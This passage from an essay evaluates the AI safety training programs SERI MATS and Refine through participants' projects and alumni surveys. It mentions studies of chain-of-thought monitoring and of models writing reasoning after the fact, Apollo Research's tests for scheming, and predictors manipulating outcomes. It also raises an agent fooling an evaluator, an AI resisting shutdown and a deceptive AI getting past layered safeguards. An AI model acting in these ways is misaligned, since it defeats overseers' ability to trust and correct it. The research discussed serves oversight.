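Tamera Lanham began thinking about her project while she was applying to SERI MATS. Language models had recently become better at logic and mathematics when prompted to write out their reasoning before answering. In a post of 3 August 2022, Lanham proposed overseeing models by having automated tools check this written reasoning for signs that a model was planning to deceive people or gain power.

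For this to work, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning actually led to the answer, and models that passed them. They would then have to block or train away the reasoning they disapproved of. Lanham concentrated on the tests. Researchers can corrupt one step of a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed that step. She acknowledged that her first tests were far from foolproof.

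One commenter objected that an AI system could kill people as a side effect of a huge project without thinking about them, so its reasoning would contain nothing to flag. Lanham replied that she was trying to catch one kind of failure and that others would remain. Another commenter said that Ought, an organization building AI tools for reasoning, was betting on a similar approach. So other people might well have developed the idea without her.

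Lanham soon joined the AI company Anthropic, where she led a larger study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and ran all its experiments. She and her colleagues found that how much models made up their reasoning after settling on an answer varied greatly between tasks, and that more capable models often did it more. This was partly bad news for her proposal, since oversight matters most for capable models.

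Later researchers continued to draw on the tests themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies and safety organizations, suggested this kind of test as one way to judge whether people can safely rely on a model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of newer reasoning models, also cites the 2023 paper. Lanham already had a background in machine learning but had been seriously involved in alignment for less than a year when she arrived at Anthropic. Her work is the best early example of a participant starting a new research direction instead of extending a mentor's.

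### Extending a mentor's agenda

Hubinger was studying how people might safely use AI systems that only make predictions. One difficulty is that a prediction can change what happens. *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, by Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, examines whether the usual way of rewarding honest forecasters still works in that situation. Treutlein worked under Hubinger, and Hudson under Leo Gao. MATS lists the paper with the winter cohort, but Gao was a mentor only in the summer, so the work probably started then.

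A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To see the problem, suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a bank will fail, and worried depositors then make the real probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because no other forecast matches the probability it brings about. The average penalty is

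(0.1 + 0.8*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.9 − 0.8*p*)*p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*)

At 50% the penalty is 0.25, the highest possible. It falls to 0.1 if the forecaster announces that the bank will certainly fail or certainly survive, although both forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points. An AI system trained to minimize this penalty would learn to push events toward the most predictable outcome.

Treutlein and Hudson then examined a possible remedy in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. During training, the system adjusts its forecast as if the forecast had no effect on the outcome, so it is not rewarded for influencing events. In the bank example, this would move the forecast toward 50%.

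With two other researchers, they turned the work into a conference paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023), which also proves limits on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be.

Much of this was less new than it first seemed. Another researcher, Alexander Pan, told Treutlein and Hudson that people in machine learning were already studying the problem as "performative prediction", and the two acknowledged that most results in their first post had counterparts in that literature. A reader had already pointed to the same literature in a comment on the trial's distillation about the prisoner's dilemma. Mentors who can correct a newcomer's misreading of alignment research may still miss relevant work in neighboring fields.

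Treutlein and Hudson also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long statement of Hubinger's agenda, and were listed third and fourth of five authors in order of contribution. The paper argued that the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of a language model may be to have it predict what trustworthy people would produce. A serious danger is that the model might instead predict the output of a malicious AI system. Hudson later developed a different scoring method, in which forecasters compete with one another and so lose their incentive to manipulate the decision. The organizers had hoped that participants would move in this way from a mentor's question to one of their own.

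Posts reporting experiments soon attracted the most attention. On the Alignment Forum's *MATS Program* page, the post on "SolidGoldMagikarp" has 138 points and one on controlling a maze-solving network has 140, while *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, which explains a mathematical theory, has 56. Points only show what forum readers liked, though, and odd behavior in models related to a famous chatbot is easier to enjoy than mathematical theory.

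### What the summer of 2023 replaced

Sixty participants, ten of them remote, did research under 15 mentors in summer 2023. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) asked them what they would have done without MATS, allowing more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% said they might have studied on their own, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company. All 17 who answered an optional question comparing MATS with their alternative thought their time would have been less useful without MATS, and eight thought it would have been much less useful.

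Many of these people were therefore going to spend the summer on alignment or something close to it. For them, the program mainly meant working near other people instead of alone. One scholar would have worked with the same mentor remotely anyway, but doubted that this would have been very productive.

The immediate results looked good. On average, scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.9 out of ten. Mentors rated how enthusiastic they were about their scholars continuing their research, and gave 94% of the scholars at least seven out of ten. However, not every mentor answered, and those who did were judging people they had chosen themselves. Rocket and colleagues also concluded that some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that MATS should have rejected them at the application stage.

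The program seems to have helped scholars apply for funding. At the start, 70% lacked confidence in writing grant proposals; by the end, 80% felt confident. Many reused parts of their research plans in applications to the LTFF. But at the end of the summer, 75% still thought their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career. Eight weeks is rarely long enough to write and publish a paper. 25 scholars went on to a four-month extension, during which MATS expected most of them to prepare their first publication.

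### Where alumni were in 2024

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, whose research stages had 5, 31, 58 and 60 participants. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded, and MATS published the results that autumn. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were still in the field.

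Alumni who had left had less reason to answer. If none of the people who ignored the survey had stayed in the field, the true share would be

0.78 × 0.46 ≈ 36%

If all of them had stayed, it would be about 90%. The lowest figure is too low, since busy researchers also ignore surveys, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. For many participants, it also came soon after the program. The summer 2023 scholars made up nearly two-fifths of the total, and some had finished their extension only a few months before.

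The fact that scholars stayed in the field also doesn't show that they stayed because of MATS. Mentors had picked applicants who were already capable and strongly motivated, and half of the 2023 scholars might have spent that summer on independent research anyway. Some of the roughly 21 respondents who were working independently in 2024 might have done much the same without the program. As with AI Safety Camp, the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence of the program's effect.

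The survey is also relevant to the worry that MATS might train people who go on to make AI more capable. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. MATS explained that it had removed four of the original five people from the count, two because they had not completed the program in the period covered and two because they had answered late. Including the two late answers would give 4.1%, or three people, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. The alignment category also included people on safety teams at companies that build advanced AI, so the low capabilities figure does not mean that few alumni worked at such companies.

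Since the program, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of job interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% of the alumni who described their progress through these interviews said MATS had not contributed to it.

### How much did alumni publish because of MATS?

Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the program. The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. A post can be important, as Lanham's was, but it needs no approval, so the number of people who posted shows activity more than quality.

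MATS also reported that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% cannot refer to everyone who answered. If it refers to those who had published, it covers about 38 of the 72 respondents. "Possibly" is also a weak claim, and MATS did not report the two answers separately.

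Respondents reported more modest effects on speed and quality. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought the program had made the quality much higher. All of these figures rely on people guessing how their year would have gone without a program that had paid and housed them. They are reasonable evidence that MATS helped some people publish, but poor evidence of how many.

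### Were peers more important than mentors?

In a MATS survey of alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, even though the program is built around its mentors. The difference is only about seven people, and respondents could rate both highly. Earlier, in summer 2023, 61% of scholars said that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor.

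Scholars had more access to their peers than to their mentors. Many mentors could spare only an hour or two a week, and more than half of the scholars surveyed in 2023 thought their mentor probably or definitely would not give them extra time if they asked. Most scholars, however, shared an office. One scholar reported that they spent all day discussing their research and quickly told one another which approaches would fail or what to read, and guessed that this made improving an idea perhaps three times faster.

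How much of the value scholars attributed to their mentor also seems to have depended on whom they already knew. Rocket and colleagues found that people who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization gave mentors more of the credit, probably because they already had colleagues and gained less from meeting new ones. People who began the summer worried about their publication record and ended it less worried also gave mentors more credit, which makes sense because a supervisor helps most when someone is trying to finish a paper. Both patterns come from a single cohort of 60.

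After her own summer, Lanham similarly advised newcomers to pool what they knew and work on projects together. She valued working with experienced people but thought there would never be enough of them.

However, the peers at MATS had been selected by mentors from several hundred applicants, and the program paid them to work full-time near many established researchers. AI Safety Camp and Richard's remote writing group also provided peers, but usually part-time and with much less expert help nearby. Everyone at MATS also had a mentor, so we can't tell from the survey whether the peers would have been as useful on their own.

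Alumni also valued having people to turn to afterwards. Among respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said these connections had made a huge difference. Still, 46% wanted more introductions to collaborators.

Money mattered less to some alumni than the organizers had expected. Scholars in summer 2023 received $4,800 a month, but 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. Others could not have afforded to take part without one, and the survey did not include people who stayed away for lack of money.

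### What some alumni regretted

MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes they reported, and many said no. Two thought they might have become better programmers or engineers without it. One said leaving for a while to work on something unrelated had slightly affected their relationship with a doctoral supervisor. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took a lot of time away from research.

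The most serious complaint came from a respondent who found the experience slightly negative overall. It made them feel that they did not belong in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement, though they did not blame only MATS. Putting newcomers among carefully selected peers can discourage as well as encourage them. People who felt this way were probably less likely to respond, so the survey may undercount them.

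Another respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints and now found short grants too stressful. MATS's founders thought many potential researchers lacked financial security, and the program had not provided it for this person.

### Apollo Research and other new organizations

One unnamed alum wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The alum was presumably a founder, since the question had invited people to mention organizations they had founded. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers do not share. It existed by the summer of 2023, when Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gave a seminar to that year's scholars. Mikita Balesni, also of Apollo, co-led the 2025 paper that recommended the kind of test Lanham had developed.

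If the founder is right, this result could matter more than dozens of forum posts. But according to Remmelt Ellen, both of Apollo's founders had attended AI Safety Camp too, so both programs may deserve some credit for it. And even if Apollo would not exist without MATS, its founders might have started something similar later or done valuable research elsewhere.

Other founders gave MATS varying amounts of credit. The respondent from Timaeus thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs said that no version of the organization would probably have existed without MATS. The PRISM Eval founder said this was only "possibly" true of PRISM Eval, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months and made its quality much higher.

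## Could Refine produce researchers with new agendas of their own?

The SERI MATS organizers expected newcomers to start on a mentor's agenda and develop their own ideas later. Adam Shimi feared that by then they would already see the problem the way their mentor did. From August to October 2022 he ran Refine, a program for five people who would work on their own ideas from the start. A few weeks after it ended, he scored it zero out of five and said he had no plans for another cohort. His score was probably accurate as of that November. But some of the five later did unusual work, and a single group of that size was too small to show much about the method.

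### Shimi's argument

Shimi explained the program in a post that Conjecture published in July 2022. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. No existing approach to alignment looks able to solve the whole problem.
2. In difficult sciences, important discoveries have often come from combining evidence that many people found from different angles.
3. The field therefore needs more people working on alignment in very different ways.
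4. Newcomers who learn from an established researcher absorb that person's assumptions about what the problem is, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach.
5. Almost every program that trains conceptual researchers relies on this kind of teaching.
6. So a program that wants new approaches has to help newcomers in some other way.

The first step is the easiest to accept. Shimi expected many existing approaches to be "productive mistakes", attempts that would not solve alignment but that other researchers could build on. He thought they would be even less sufficient if powerful AI was coming soon.

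He relied on the history of science for the second step, citing a few cases such as the research on electrolysis and atoms that Hasok Chang describes in *Is Water H2O?*. Such cases can show that a science gains from rival approaches, but not how many a small field can support. If only about 200 people worked on alignment, as one of Leong's interviewees had guessed, everyone who started a new approach left fewer people to test the old ones.

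Shimi argued that none of the other programs did what he wanted. He called SERI MATS an "accelerated PhD", and thought the same of the 2022 AI Safety Camp, which he had helped to run. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, didn't ask participants to produce research, and he thought it strongly reflected how the researcher Richard Ngo saw the problem. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, came closest, but it aimed at diversity and not necessarily at new alignment researchers or new approaches.

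### Does a mentor narrow a newcomer's thinking?

A defender of SERI MATS could reply that beginners learn fastest on an agenda that already works, and can leave it later. A beginner without a mentor may spend months on an idea before hearing an objection that every experienced researcher knows. Learning someone's assumptions may also be the best way to find out which are wrong.

Some SERI MATS participants, such as Rubi Hudson and Tamera Lanham, pursued ideas of their own. Their examples show that a mentor's influence need not be permanent, though two people are too few to judge how common this is.

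The reply is weaker if people can't afford to leave their mentor's agenda. Yams and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report for MATS, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, that funders preferred proposals on a few existing research directions to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". So someone who has learned a mentor's agenda can apply for grants to continue it, but may not find anyone willing to fund a different one.

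One critic of that report asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 people in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Interpretability would have nearly all the jobs, money and ideas for further projects, even if agent foundations were more promising. If the critic is right, funders and employers narrow the range of research at least as much as mentors do, and a three-month program without mentors would change little.

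Shimi had no data comparing newcomers with and without mentors. He also paid little attention at first to another possible cause, that applicants to alignment programs tend to resemble one another before anyone teaches them. He came to see this as a serious problem after running Refine.

### Five participants and their host

Shimi advertised the program in April 2022 and listed what he wanted in applicants, in order of priority. He most wanted them to be "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep finding new ways around an obstacle. His second priority was access to strange or unfamiliar ideas. He ranked knowledge of alignment last because he thought it could help people get started but might also limit what seemed sensible to them.

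To explain where new ideas come from, he retold a story from a book on game design about a juggler who did tricks nobody else could do. The juggler had taken one from a ballet, one from a flock of geese and one from a paper-punching machine, and advised other jugglers to take inspiration from anything except one another.

Shimi chose five people:

- Linda Linsefors, who had helped to start AI Safety Camp
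- Chin Ze Shen, an engineer from the oil and gas industry
- Paul Bricman
- Tamsin Leake
- Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel

Four of Refine's five participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. According to Shimi, two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. So Refine did not test what complete beginners could do.

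The LTFF paid for the cohort. The program offered each participant about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. At that rate, the stipends for all five came to about $45,000. Each stipend was much lower than the one SERI MATS offered that summer, but enough for someone to work on their ideas full-time.

Conjecture ran Refine's operations and provided its London offices. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* describes Conjecture as a venture-funded London company founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and lists Shimi among several early staff who had been independent researchers. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research or collaborate with the company afterwards. Conjecture might still benefit, since Shimi offered to help participants get grants or jobs, including at Conjecture, and the company planned to expand the program if it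 went well.

### Twelve weeks of ideas and criticism

Before the program began, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of alignment: Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Nate Soares. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science, including the idea of productive mistakes, and a week on what makes alignment hard and how existing approaches relate to one another.

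The other ten weeks followed a loop. A participant proposed an idea and discussed it with Shimi. They identified its hidden assumptions, what was interesting about it, and where it failed. If they saw no way to improve it, or decided it was irrelevant or could wait, the participant wrote it up and started on something new. Otherwise the participant went on to the questions the discussion had raised.

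Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, meaning a supervisor who can see the value and faults of almost any approach and does not teach their own agenda. He hoped this would keep participants close to the hard parts of the problem without tying them to one view of it. It would also save established conceptual researchers time.

But Shimi, though a generalist, had assumptions of his own. He later wrote that he and the participants had mostly discussed two of his ideas. "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" was his account of why alignment is hard, and "Epistemological Vigilance" was his term for looking out for unexamined assumptions. He was also the only mentor, so all five participants got most of their guidance from him, whereas the SERI MATS cohort that summer had seven mentors. Each SERI MATS participant probably learned a narrower view, but the cohort as a whole may have heard a wider range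 of views.

Shimi also worried about the effect of constant judgment on people whose work might not show results for years. He decided to evaluate participants at selection and again after the program, and to focus on helping them in between. Unlike SERI MATS, Refine did not cut participants partway through, so they could show Shimi a bad idea without risking their place.

### How one idea changed

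Chin's posts show how the loop worked. At the end of the first week, Chin admitted to having missed the central difficulty of alignment for a year or two, despite reading the standard books and taking AGI Safety Fundamentals. Engineers in oil and gas list the specific ways a process could fail and estimate how likely each is. Chin had looked for similarly specific failures in AI, and could not see why "killing all of humanity" should be likely when an AI system could do so many other things.

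A week later, Chin (2022) drew on this background for a proposal, *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, which described six tools from industry and asked what each might do for AI. One of them, the bow-tie diagram, has a dangerous event at its center. Possible causes are on the left, with the measures that might stop them, and consequences are on the right, with the measures that might limit the damage.

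The proposal assumed that AI would improve slowly and cause a series of worsening accidents that people could learn from. It did not cover an AI system that suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. Chin acknowledged this, warned that the approach might distract people from the hard part of the problem, and offered the proposal as a productive mistake. One reader liked having a chart that showed why an improbable danger can still be intolerable. Another linked to a safety blogger's criticism of the same kind of chart.

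Chin then spent much of September learning. *Levels of goals and alignment* tried to sort out terms that had confused Chin for a long time, and two more posts discussed a course on machine learning safety. Chin returned to the bow tie at the end of October in *Embedding safety in ML development*, with a clearer account of what makes an AI system harmful. The system must have the wrong goals (misalignment), pursue them hard (optimization) and be able to affect the world (influence). A system that lacks any of the three should not cause this kind of catastrophe. Chin then looked at possible barriers and how they could fail:

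| Part of the diagram | Possible barrier | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: misalignment | Train the system on examples designed to fool it | It may get worse at ordinary tasks and still be misaligned |
| Threat: optimization | Have it pick at random from the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one | Nobody knows which percentage would be both useful and safe |
| Threat: influence | Penalize it for causing large changes in the world | Small changes can also do harm |
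| Consequences | Install an off switch | The system may resist being shut down |

Engineers stack barriers because each one stops some accidents that the others miss. If four barriers each let through one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But an AI system trying to deceive its developers might look for a way around all the barriers at once, in which case the calculation would no longer hold. Chin called the barriers slices of Swiss cheese and did not claim that any number of them would guarantee safety.

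The second version was more useful than the first. The August post listed tools and raised questions, while the October post gave one tool a definite structure and applied it to image classifiers, language models and a system that could control a robot arm. The column of failures also resembles Shimi's habit of asking where an idea fails. Chin thanked Shimi, Gietelink Oldenziel and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy for their feedback, but wrote that none of the ideas were new. The loop had turned a rough analogy into a competent framework, but not a radically different agenda.

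### A faster way through the loop

Unlike Chin, who kept developing one idea, Bricman explored many alignment proposals during the program and collected seven posts about them in *Hypothesis Subspace*. The first, "Oversight Leagues", appeared on 9 September, and the next two followed on 12 and 16 September.

In "Oversight Leagues", people give an evaluator a fixed set of examples of good behavior. An AI agent then tries to produce behavior that the evaluator will wrongly accept. Each attempt becomes an example of what to reject, so the evaluator should get better as the agent does.

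Shimi objected that many evaluators could agree with the original examples, and he saw no argument that training would produce the one people wanted. Suppose every example of good behavior shows a robot cleaning a room without breaking anything. An evaluator might learn that people value unbroken objects, or only that they don't want to see broken ones. Both fit the examples, but a robot that broke something and hid the pieces would satisfy the second.

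Bricman was not sure that pressure from the agent would solve this. Image generators trained in a similar contest produce pictures that look much more realistic than random noise, which was encouraging, but they still make visible errors. Another reader pointed out that the evaluator never asked anyone what they wanted, and Bricman agreed this was a shortcoming.

This was the quick, detailed criticism that Shimi thought beginners lacked. Bricman got much less of it from the public. LessWrong's *Refine* page lists 19 posts by participants. Eight have no comments, and Bricman wrote five of those. The participants' most popular posts were candid ones, such as Chin's admission about missing the point and Gietelink Oldenziel's list of posts that would never get written, and none of the research proposals scored as highly.

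### Zero out of five

*What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022) defined the program's goal as creating conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Shimi wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Steve Byrnes, and he scored the result as zero out of five. By late November, two participants were pursuing their own research bets (ideas promising enough to try for a few months), but neither bet was radically different from established work. A third was still developing a bet, the fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

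That test was harder than Shimi's original one. In April he had wanted each participant to finish with a research bet that deserved funding and another six months of work. Two participants might have passed the original test, though he did not report whether anyone had agreed to fund them.

Shimi was still pleased with much of what had happened. Participants had posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum and met many researchers. He thought they had all become more productive, some at writing and others at improving their ideas. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All the participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

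Two people, Bricman and Chin, wrote 15 of the 19 posts on LessWrong's list. Linsefors wrote one and Leake none, though the list is missing some posts. The praise for participants' understanding is hard to interpret. Shimi admitted in a footnote that some participants already worked in alignment and that other researchers had given negative feedback. He gave the positive comments more weight because people in the field are usually critical, but did not report how many comments of each kind there were.

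The unanimous recommendations show that the participants valued the program. But anyone with a serious complaint had reasons to keep it mild, because anonymity would have given little protection in a group of five and Shimi had promised to help participants apply for grants.

### What Shimi thought went wrong

Shimi blamed himself for not aiming hard enough at the goal. He had advertised on the websites, Slack groups and Discord servers of effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he saw no chance that a linguist or sociologist would have applied. PIBBSS had recruited a more varied group, but even its organizers had trouble attracting social scientists.

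He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four things: wanting to work on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each needed to improve on at least one.

Those two lessons are hard to apply together. A sociologist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to want to work on it immediately. Strict selection also needs many applicants. If half the applicants had each of the four traits, and the traits were unrelated, one in 16 would have all four. To find five such people, Shimi would have needed about 80 applicants, and more if those five also had to come from unfamiliar fields.

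Shimi's last criticism was of the program itself, which he now thought should have begun with a broad survey of current research, exercises in finding holes in people's accounts of alignment, and other structured practice. Participants did come to understand the problem, but this took time. Until they did, he couldn't help improve their ideas without first working out how those ideas related to it. In April he had planned to spend the first month on different views of alignment. By July he had cut the opening stage to two weeks, half of it on the history and philosophy of science. His original plan might have served participants like Chin better.

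Shimi did not blame the decision not to use mentors with their own agendas. Yet the results fit his theory poorly. If established researchers' assumptions were the main obstacle, removing those mentors should have produced more unusual work, but the two participants with research bets still ended up close to established approaches. They may have already absorbed the assumptions from the websites through which he found them, or they may have chosen these approaches because they were good.

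### Why there was no second cohort

By November, Shimi also doubted that he had chosen the right goal. Creating new researchers, he wrote, leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He thought this might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how to make progress on alignment, and he considered its work more fundamental and more neglected than training new researchers. He also thought he was worse at running a program than almost any other organizer he knew.

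That is a good reason for Shimi to stop, but it doesn't rule out someone else trying. When a reader asked whether someone should start a second Refine, he replied that SERI MATS and PIBBSS would probably provide most of its value. He had come up with Refine when there was little conceptual research training anywhere, and nothing in person for people outside the United States. He had also shared his ideas with the SERI MATS organizers, including a reading list on the history of science, and expected them to use some of it. He did not expect SERI MATS to reach people from very different backgrounds.

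SERI MATS was a poor substitute for Refine as a source of new agendas. The reader had already pointed out that it matched each participant with a mentor and did not generally encourage new agendas. Someone from its first trial recalled that round as more open-ended than later ones. The program then moved toward experiments, which Shimi had not wanted more of. In 2024 a MATS representative wrote that the program wanted to keep supporting novel ideas as far as its constraints allowed, "but we aren't Refine".

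### The missing outside reviews

Before the program started, Shimi announced that five researchers (Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar) had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Their reviews would have been valuable because Shimi selected, supervised and scored the participants himself.

Shimi's retrospective includes no judgment from any of the five, and none of the posts on LessWrong's list is a review by one of them. Some of the five may have been among the researchers whose mixed feedback he summarized, but he doesn't give those researchers' names or reasons, so a reader can't tell which participants impressed them or whether they would have agreed with the score of zero. Outside critics who assessed Conjecture in 2023 also relied on his retrospective for their opinion of Refine.

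Even published reviews would have needed careful reading, because four of the five reviewers were people Shimi had named as models, each with an agenda of their own. If he was right that established researchers pass on their assumptions, those assumptions might also have made the reviewers unenthusiastic about a truly different approach. But they were also the people most likely to notice that an apparently new idea was old or mistaken. Shimi could have reduced the problem by asking them to judge originality and promise separately, and by adding a reviewer or two from outside alignment.

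### What participants did later

Chin kept working on how to analyze risks, and by 2024 had joined AI Standards Lab, which grew out of Koen Holtman's project at AI Safety Camp. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a large catalog of ways general-purpose AI can become dangerous and measures to manage those dangers. Chin, Holtman and Ariel Gil were among its six authors. They put the catalog in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it freely.

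The link to Refine is even clearer in Chin's later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Chin examined six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control over AI. He classified each by seven features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and traced how an initial hazard could lead step by step to damage, much like following a line across the bow tie from left to right. The purpose is also similar, since someone who knows the steps can look for places to interrupt them.

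Chin has therefore pursued a connected set of questions for three years, which can reasonably be called a research agenda. It is unusual for someone from an alignment program, but it adapts methods long used in other industries and has more to do with standards and governance than with the conceptual research Shimi had in mind. Refine was also only partly responsible for it. Chin already thought about safety this way in the oil and gas industry, and AI Safety Camp indirectly created the organization where the work continued. Refine probably contributed three paid months and several knowledgeable critics while Chin worked out how the method applied to AI.

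Leake came closer to Shimi's goal. In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a small nonprofit, to work on formulating a mathematical goal that even an extremely capable AI system could safely maximize. The work belongs to agent foundations, but the approach was Leake's own, and few others were trying anything like it. The same year, Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematical statistics to study how structure develops inside a neural network during training. That approach also owed a great deal to the other founders.

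Linsefors went back to organizing AI Safety Camp. This may be the neglected opportunity Shimi mentioned, though he did not say which participant he meant. Linsefors had known about the camp's needs since 2018, so Refine may only have given her time to decide what to do next.

Shimi had expected most or all of the participants to make relevant contributions to the field, and that prediction has held up better than the score of zero out of five. Whether the score should now rise to one depends mainly on whether one considers Leake's approach at Orthogonal radically different or another version of agent foundations. Either way, it is unclear how much Refine contributed to that approach, since Leake may have been one of the participants who had already thought about alignment for a long time.

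### How much can five people show?

Very few researchers ever develop an agenda that others recognize as new. Shimi named five examples, or 2.5% of a field of about 200 people. He did not mean the list to be complete, so suppose that a good program could raise the chance to 10% for each participant. The probability that none of five would succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Even a program that worked this well would usually have no successes. By the usual statistical standard, zero successes out of five only rules out success rates above about 45%, and nobody should have expected a rate that high. One success out of five would also be inconclusive, because it is compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

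If each participant had a 10% chance of success, an organizer would need 22 participants, or four to five cohorts the size of Refine's, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. At 2.5%, the organizer would need 91. These figures also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a new agenda and waits long enough to see whether a participant produces one.

Shimi judged Refine less than a month after it ended, though even Wentworth had needed about a year to get a first grant. A researcher who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought his judgment was too harsh. The researcher considered three months clearly too short and expected variations on existing approaches to be the most common kind of success, even when an organizer did everything right.

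Another researcher in the same discussion suggested that established researchers could give an earlier answer by judging whether participants seemed well on the way to a promising new direction. They would look at whether participants could both generate ideas and discard bad ones, and whether participants kept facing the hard parts of the problem. Refine might have earned some credit by this measure in November 2022, but that would have required the reviews that Shimi did not publish.

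The same researcher wanted funders to pay promising newcomers to think about alignment from scratch for three years, with a year's salary at first and a review before renewal. The MATS representative doubted that money alone would be enough, because newcomers might also need mentors, ways to discover their mistakes and a supportive place to work. At Refine's rate, three years of stipends would cost about $108,000 per person, or nearly $2.4 million for even 22 people, before housing, staff or office space. A funder could start with fewer people, follow them for longer, and publish the reviewers' opinions when the program ended and again two years later.

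## Did participants stay independent or join organizations?

None of the three programs offered anything close to three years of paid time to think. AI Safety Camp and Refine supported people for a few months. MATS has described its aim as preparing people to join existing organizations, found new ones or do independent research, and by 2026 most alumni still in the field had probably joined or founded organizations. MATS pays most participants for more than half a year before they have to choose, so it makes independent research possible for longer, but mainly as a step toward a job.

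### What "80% in AI safety" includes

In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 past participants had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants from Coefficient Giving or the LTFF, which he thought was fine, but he did not say how many. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were working independently. A grant that ends after a year is not a permanent job, so the 80% figure is evidence that participants stayed in AI safety, but weak evidence that they found secure jobs.

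It is also unclear whom the 80% figure covers. MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 program applied it to alumni in general, but an earlier call limited it to people who graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because the program still pays many recent participants, who have not had to find work.

According to the earlier call, more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and other organizations. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so at least 44% of them had joined an organization. If 80% were still in the field, at most a little over a third were doing independent research or other AI safety work. MATS also reported that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

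MATS now provides some of the support that independent grants used to provide. About 75% of participants stay on after the first three months for a funded extension of six to twelve months. In 2023, fewer than half stayed on, and the extension lasted four months. Kidd stressed that MATS does not employ these people. They receive grants from a third party, while MATS provides an office, housing and mentors. Someone who stays for the full extension gets 15 months of support, compared with the nine that Richard, the programmer in Kagoshima, received from Christiano without a mentor.

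Participants who choose another grant over a company job give up a lot of money to stay independent. MATS participants in summer 2026 received $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $65,000 a year at that rate. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company might earn around $350,000. He put the pay of research scientists at FAR AI, a nonprofit, at $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought it might have risen since. He gave these figures from memory, but the gap between grants and company pay would be large even if they were far off.

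### How people moved between programs

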